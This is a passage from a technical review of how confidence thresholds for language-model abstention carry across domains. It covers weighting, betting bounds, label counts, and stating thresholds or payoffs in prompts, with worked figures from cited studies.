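To weight source questions by their similarity to unlabelled target questions, Lin and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two domains apart from numerical summaries of the questions. With equal numbers of questions from each domain, its output gives the weights:

weight = chance that the question is from the target ÷ chance that it is from the source

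If the classifier gives a source question an 80% chance of being from the target, the question gets a weight of 4, while a 20% chance gives it a weight of 0.25. The method then chooses the cutoff from the weighted source scores, holding back some weight as a safety margin.

The resulting guarantee applies to sets of answers, not to selective error. For each multiple-choice question, the system returns every option whose probability passes the cutoff, and the aim is for 90% of these sets to contain the right answer. An operator could turn this into an abstention rule by answering only when the set has a single option, but the 90% guarantee would not apply to those answers alone. Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain the right answer and 40 sets have one option. If all ten failures are among those 40, ten of the 40 answers are wrong, a selective error of 25%. *SHIFT-JEV* tested a rule of this kind,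 without the similarity weights. The rule's selective error exceeded 10% in 14 of 27 tests with the smaller model and nine of 27 with the larger one.

Lin and colleagues tested their method with 16 open models on 17 subjects from MMLU, choosing the cutoff on one subject and applying it to another in all 272 ordered pairs. Without weights, every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Weighting raised the median for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, though some pairs still missed the target. Weighting also made the sets somewhat larger. The scores came from the models' internal probabilities, so they were not black-box signals.

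The proof allows a shortfall from 90% that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two domains. The shortfall is small if questions with similar summaries also have similarly distributed scores, but the operator can't check this assumption without target labels. It could fail when difficulty changes within a subject. A school question and a graduate question about the same reaction may have similar summaries, but the model may be far less reliable on the graduate question.

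Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. Lin and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If 20 of 1,000 source questions have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 44.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* includes a test of weighting with abstention that moves a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge. Weighting raised coverage from 28.8% to about 38%, still far below the coverage of a threshold certified on ARC Challenge itself. The paper gives no error rates for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the extra answers were reliable.

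In another transfer, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the system answered no questions, with or without weights. The researchers conclude that the two datasets are incompatible for transfer. But the system also answered none when they certified a threshold on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, so the cause may have been the model or its score rather than the change of dataset.

### Starting a target-domain test from source results

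Basu's method, called transfer-informed betting, uses labelled questions from the target domain and treats the source results only as a starting point. It tests possible error rates by betting against them. To test a rate of 10%, for example, the method starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each target question that the system will not give a wrong answer. With the largest bet allowed, the stake grows by 5% after a win and shrinks by 45% after a loss. If the true rate were 10%, this bet would be fair:

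0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

A stake of 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 through fair bets. If it reaches 10, the operator can rule out an error rate of 10% with 90% confidence. At the largest bet, reaching 10 takes 48 questions in a row without a wrong answer.

The best bet size depends on the true error rate, which the method estimates as it goes. Without source results, it starts from an assumed error rate of 50%, and Basu estimates that it needs about 20 questions to recover from this poor start. With source results, it starts from the source error rate and gives that rate as much weight as 50 target questions.

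The guarantee requires the labelled target questions to be independent draws from the target domain, but the source domain does not have to resemble the target. The method sets each bet before seeing the outcome, so a bet against the true error rate is fair whatever the source results were. A misleading source leads to badly sized bets and a looser bound, which lowers coverage, but the guarantee still holds.

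Basu tested the method on a small classifier that sorts requests to personal assistants by purpose. The score was the classifier's highest probability, which is not a black-box signal. The source dataset had eight purposes and the target dataset had 20. Basu used 134 labelled target requests to set the threshold and the other 146 to test it.

At a 10% budget, coverage was 18.5% with or without the source results, and the Clopper-Pearson bound gave the same figure. At 5%, the source results raised coverage from 5.5% to 6.9%, or from eight requests to ten. They did not change coverage at the other four budgets. Basu also reports that coverage at the 10% budget was 5.4 times as high as with a simpler bound, but betting without source results achieved the same gain.

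The budget in these tests limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those the system declined. If a system answers 18.5% of requests, a 10% budget would allow more than half of its answers to be wrong. An operator who wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong needs a bound on selective error, and would probably have to accept even lower coverage.

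## Re-tuning the threshold with questions from the new domain

Basu's method needs labelled questions from the target domain. An operator who has some can also, more simply, ignore the source results and use those questions to tune a new threshold. Whether that works depends first on the number of labelled questions.

### How many labels a new threshold needs

Suppose an operator tests a single threshold and finds no errors among the n answers that pass it. If the true selective error were α, a result this clean would have a probability of (1 − α)^n. To certify the threshold with a failure chance of δ, the operator needs enough answers to bring that probability down to δ:

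n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

With a 10% budget and a δ of 5%, this comes to 28.4, so the operator needs 29 answers. A 5% budget requires 59. A single wrong answer raises the first figure to 46, the smallest n for which:

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

Only answers that pass the threshold count toward n, so at 50% coverage the operator needs twice as many labelled questions.

| Wrong answers found | Answers needed, 10% budget | Labelled questions at 50% coverage | Answers needed, 5% budget | Labelled questions at 50% coverage |
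|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 58 | 59 | 118 |
| 1 | 46 | 92 | 93 | 186 |
| 2 | 61 | 122 | 124 | 248 |
| 4 | 89 | 178 | 181 | 362 |

Labeling only the minimum number of answers is risky. If the true error rate is 5% and the error budget is 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 29 answers, and so certifying the threshold, is only 23%. The chance of certification rises to 54% with 89 answers, where up to four errors are allowed, and to 81% with 179 answers, where up to 11 are allowed. Testing several thresholds also requires more labels. Dividing δ equally among five candidates raises the minimum from 29 answers to 44.

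The operator can save work by first scoring the questions, which needs no labels, and then labelling a random sample of the answers that pass the lowest candidate threshold. This avoids labelling answers the system would withhold anyway. For a single threshold, 29 labels are then enough, whatever the coverage.

### From MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* shows how coverage grows with the number of labels. The researchers certified thresholds for Llama-3.1-8B at a 10% error budget and applied them to ARC Challenge. The score was again an internal probability, but the minimum number of answers is the same for any signal. With a threshold from MMLU-Pro alone, the model answered 28.8% of the ARC questions.

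| Labelled ARC questions | Coverage, threshold from ARC labels only | Coverage, ARC and MMLU-Pro labels pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Certification requires at least 29 answers, so it is impossible with 25 labels. With 50 labels, a threshold can pass only if at least 29 of the 50 answers clear it, so its coverage must be roughly 58% or more. The reported 27.7% is therefore probably an average of trials with coverage around that level and trials with zero coverage because no threshold passed. An operator with 50 labels would then have about an even chance, at best, of getting a threshold.

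Pooling the two datasets helped only when ARC labels were very scarce. Llama was much less accurate on MMLU-Pro, and its errors there kept the pooled threshold strict. The pooled threshold also loses its guarantee on ARC, since the pool is not a sample of ARC questions.

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions when the researchers tried to transfer thresholds from MMLU-Pro. Both models got more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and certification found no usable threshold to transfer. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that these models' scores shifted more between the datasets. When the researchers certified on ARC itself, Qwen answered 84.9% of the questions and Gemma 29.4%.

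The failed transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA does not isolate the effect of a new domain either, since tuning on 500 TriviaQA labels also produced no usable threshold. That was enough labels to find one, because a threshold admitting only the 30 most confident answers would have passed if all 30 had been right. Those answers must therefore have included errors, which suggests a weak model or a weak score. The paper's score is defined by comparing answer options, which TriviaQA questions do not have.

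The labels must also be accurate. In another test, the researchers flipped a random share of the ARC labels before certifying a threshold for Qwen. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 83.0% with 1% of labels flipped, to 56.6% with 5%, and to 8.5% with 10%. Flipping makes right answers look wrong, so at 10% even a perfect model would appear to make as many errors as the budget allows.

### Plenty of labels and a weak signal

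Stated confidence can run into the same limit as the TriviaQA test, even with thousands of labels. *I-CALM* describes certified thresholds for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, based on about 2,850 labelled questions and tested on the other 11,400. The model first chose whether to answer or decline. When it declined, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway, so every question had an answer and a stated confidence. For the results below, the prompt also listed the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

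| Error budget | Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none found | 0% | no answers |
| 20% | 0.88 | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 44% | 25% |
| 40% | 0.37 | 61% | 35% |

The failure at 10% was probably mainly because even GPT-5 mini's most confident answers were wrong too often. The researchers attribute it to the size of the labelled sample and their cautious correction for testing 101 thresholds. But even with that correction, a threshold can pass with only 73 answers, under 3% of the labelled questions, if all of them are correct.

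### Separate thresholds for 51 languages

Yao and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for gpt-6-luna in each MASSIVE language, using 83 labelled requests per language and a 5% error budget. They did not certify these thresholds. On 67 other requests per language, the error rate stayed within the budget in 34 of the 51 languages. Coverage in those 34 ranged from 31% to 79%.

Much of that range is probably noise from tuning. The tuned thresholds gave 31% coverage for traditional Chinese and 72% for simplified Chinese, although the model's accuracy on the two was similar (76% and 79%). Coverage was also similar (49% and 55%) when both used a threshold of 0.9. For German, the English threshold gave 76% coverage and a 2% error, and the German threshold cut coverage to 42% without meaningfully reducing the error. The Norwegian threshold instead raised coverage from 69% to 87%, but it also raised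 the error from 7% to 16%.

The test is also noisy. At 70% coverage, only 47 of the 67 requests get an answer, and three wrong answers put a language over the budget. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 5% would fail this test 42% of the time.

Yao and colleagues repeated the exercise with more labels, three companies' models and 200 random splits of 1,000 requests. The first number in each cell of the next table is the share of cases in which ordinary tuning exceeded the 5% budget on new requests. The second is the share in which certification at 90% confidence found a threshold.

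| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 62%, 0% | 58%, 0.2% | 54%, 4% |
| 150 | 59%, 2% | 56%, 30% | 53%, 27% |
| 300 | 51%, 11% | 53%, 63% | 50%, 55% |
| 500 | 49%, 18% | 53%, 87% | 51%, 78% |

More labels barely reduce how often ordinary tuning exceeds the 5% error budget, because the rule picks the most permissive threshold that meets the budget on the labeled sample. The true error therefore ends up close to 5%, and about half the time slightly above it. On small samples, the share of misses rises above half because the rule tends to pick thresholds that met the budget by luck. More labels mainly make the misses smaller. With 500 labels, the average error on new requests was 5.1% to 5.2%. That may be acceptable to an operator who can tolerate small overruns, but a firm limit requires certifying the threshold or tuning to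 a stricter target.

Certifying a threshold at 90% confidence with a 5% error budget takes 45 answers without an error. The procedure began at a threshold of 0.99, but in the first test no language had more than 26 of its 83 tuning requests above 0.99, so the procedure stopped at the first step every time. An operator can avoid this by checking unlabelled scores beforehand and starting at a threshold that enough answers will pass.

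New thresholds made error rates more similar across languages but left coverage unequal. With 500 labels per language and the same 5% target, English coverage was 17 to 19 percentage points above the average of the other languages for all three models.

### Rescaling the score and keeping the cutoff

An operator can also keep the threshold fixed and use the labelled questions to convert each score into a probability of being right. As with the odds correction, a conversion that preserves the order of the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. However, the same conversion works with any threshold, so the operator can reuse it if the penalty for wrong answers changes later. It also uses information from labelled questions that score below the threshold. The conversion alone does not guarantee a limit on errors.

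Moon tested this with self-evaluation scores from 12 versions of small open models. Half of the 500 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The labels for each conversion came from other questions in the same set. On average, the models answered 46% of the questions at a cutoff of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75 they answered 17% with 82% accuracy, and at 0.9 they answered 4% with 89% accuracy. The cutoffs therefore worked roughly as intended, unlike when Moon took the labels from one dataset and tested on the other.

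A couple of hundred labelled questions may be enough to re-tune the threshold. For OLMo 3 7B, Moon gave one point for a right answer and deducted three for a wrong one, which makes 0.75 the right cutoff. The result averaged −0.89 points per question with unconverted scores, −0.04 with a conversion based on 100 labels, +0.02 with 200 labels, and +0.04 with 2,540. The labelled questions came from TriviaQA, while half the test questions came from PopQA, so using labels drawn entirely from the target domain might have given better results.

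If only base accuracy has changed, the odds correction needs just the target accuracy, which 100 labels can estimate to within about 10 points.

### Fixing coverage without labels

An operator can keep coverage constant using only the scores from a batch of target questions, by sorting them and setting the threshold where the desired share passes. A batch of 400 questions is enough to keep coverage within about five percentage points of a 50% target. Tied scores can still make the desired coverage unreachable. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was 100 so often that no threshold on that signal could have produced 50% coverage.

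Holding coverage constant keeps the workload of human staff steady, but the error can still change, as it did for Phi-3 on the two mathematics datasets that Davidov and colleagues used.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports a more encouraging result, though its method first needed labels to certify separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard ARC questions. The researchers then used unlabelled test scores to set a single threshold with the same overall coverage as the separate ones. When the test contained more hard questions than the tuning set, coverage was 35% for Qwen3-4B. Even in the worst of the three groups, the error exceeded 10% in only 1% of trials with either the single threshold or the separate ones.

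The single threshold was safe because coverage was low. Ordinary certified thresholds, which let the model answer more questions, exceeded the limit in their worst group in 70% to 96% of trials across the settings. The labelled questions had established that 35% coverage was safe. Without them, an operator choosing between thresholds for 35% and 85% coverage could not have told from the scores which was too high.

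### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The operator can also tell the model the threshold and let it decide when to abstain. If models followed this instruction accurately, the operator could use the same prompt in every domain.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and told it to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. They varied this threshold from 0% to 100%. They also measured the model's confidence in a separate run, from its calibrated internal probabilities. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not at the stated point. Apart from a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was:

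threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction exactly, the stated threshold would equal the confidence at which it withheld half its answers. By the formula, GPT-4o withheld about half of the answers in which it had 80% confidence when told to abstain only below 46%. For answers in which it had 60% confidence, it withheld about half when the stated threshold was only 10%.

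The multiplier ranged from 0.66 to 1.80 across four models, so the same stated threshold leads to different behaviour in each. Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases at a stated threshold of 100% and used the one with the highest abstention rate. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions. The study used only one dataset, so it does not show whether a model would apply the threshold the same way in another domain.

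Changing the stated threshold had little effect on how often smaller open models abstained. Moon found that, at a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though a higher threshold should raise it.

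Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow four stated thresholds. The trained model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at a threshold of 0.75, asking it to reply in a few words raised coverage from about 5% to 93%. More capable models do better. In an earlier test that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 their accuracy on the questions they answered was still below the stated threshold.

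### Stating the payoffs

Announcing payoffs leaves the model to work out the threshold. If a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns c, answering pays when the chance of being right is at least:

(b + c) ÷ (a + b)

*I-CALM* tests GPT-5 mini on PopQA with some extreme payoffs. The coverage figures marked "about" follow from the published error rates.

| Right, wrong, abstain | Chance of being right that justifies an answer | Coverage | Selective error |
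|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 42% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 45% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 43% |
| +1, −1, +40 | none is high enough | about 43% | 29% |

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had almost no effect. Increasing the reward for abstaining reduced coverage, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions when abstaining always had the higher reward. An operator can therefore use rewards and penalties to make a model more cautious, but cannot calculate the resulting error rate from them.

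The researchers also kept the payoffs at +1, −1 and +0.4 and changed the questions. SimpleQA-Verified is a refined set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions.

| Questions | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 96% | 14% |
| PopQA | 69% | 42% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 81% | 87% |

The full I-CALM prompt adds principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, it separated right from wrong answers better than a prompt with only the payoffs, as measured by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. This benefit carried over between datasets, but the error rate varied widely. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's selective error was 14% on TriviaQA, 36% on PopQA and 87% on SimpleQA-Verified, so an operator who had checked the prompt only on TriviaQA would have expected far too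 low an error rate on SimpleQA-Verified.
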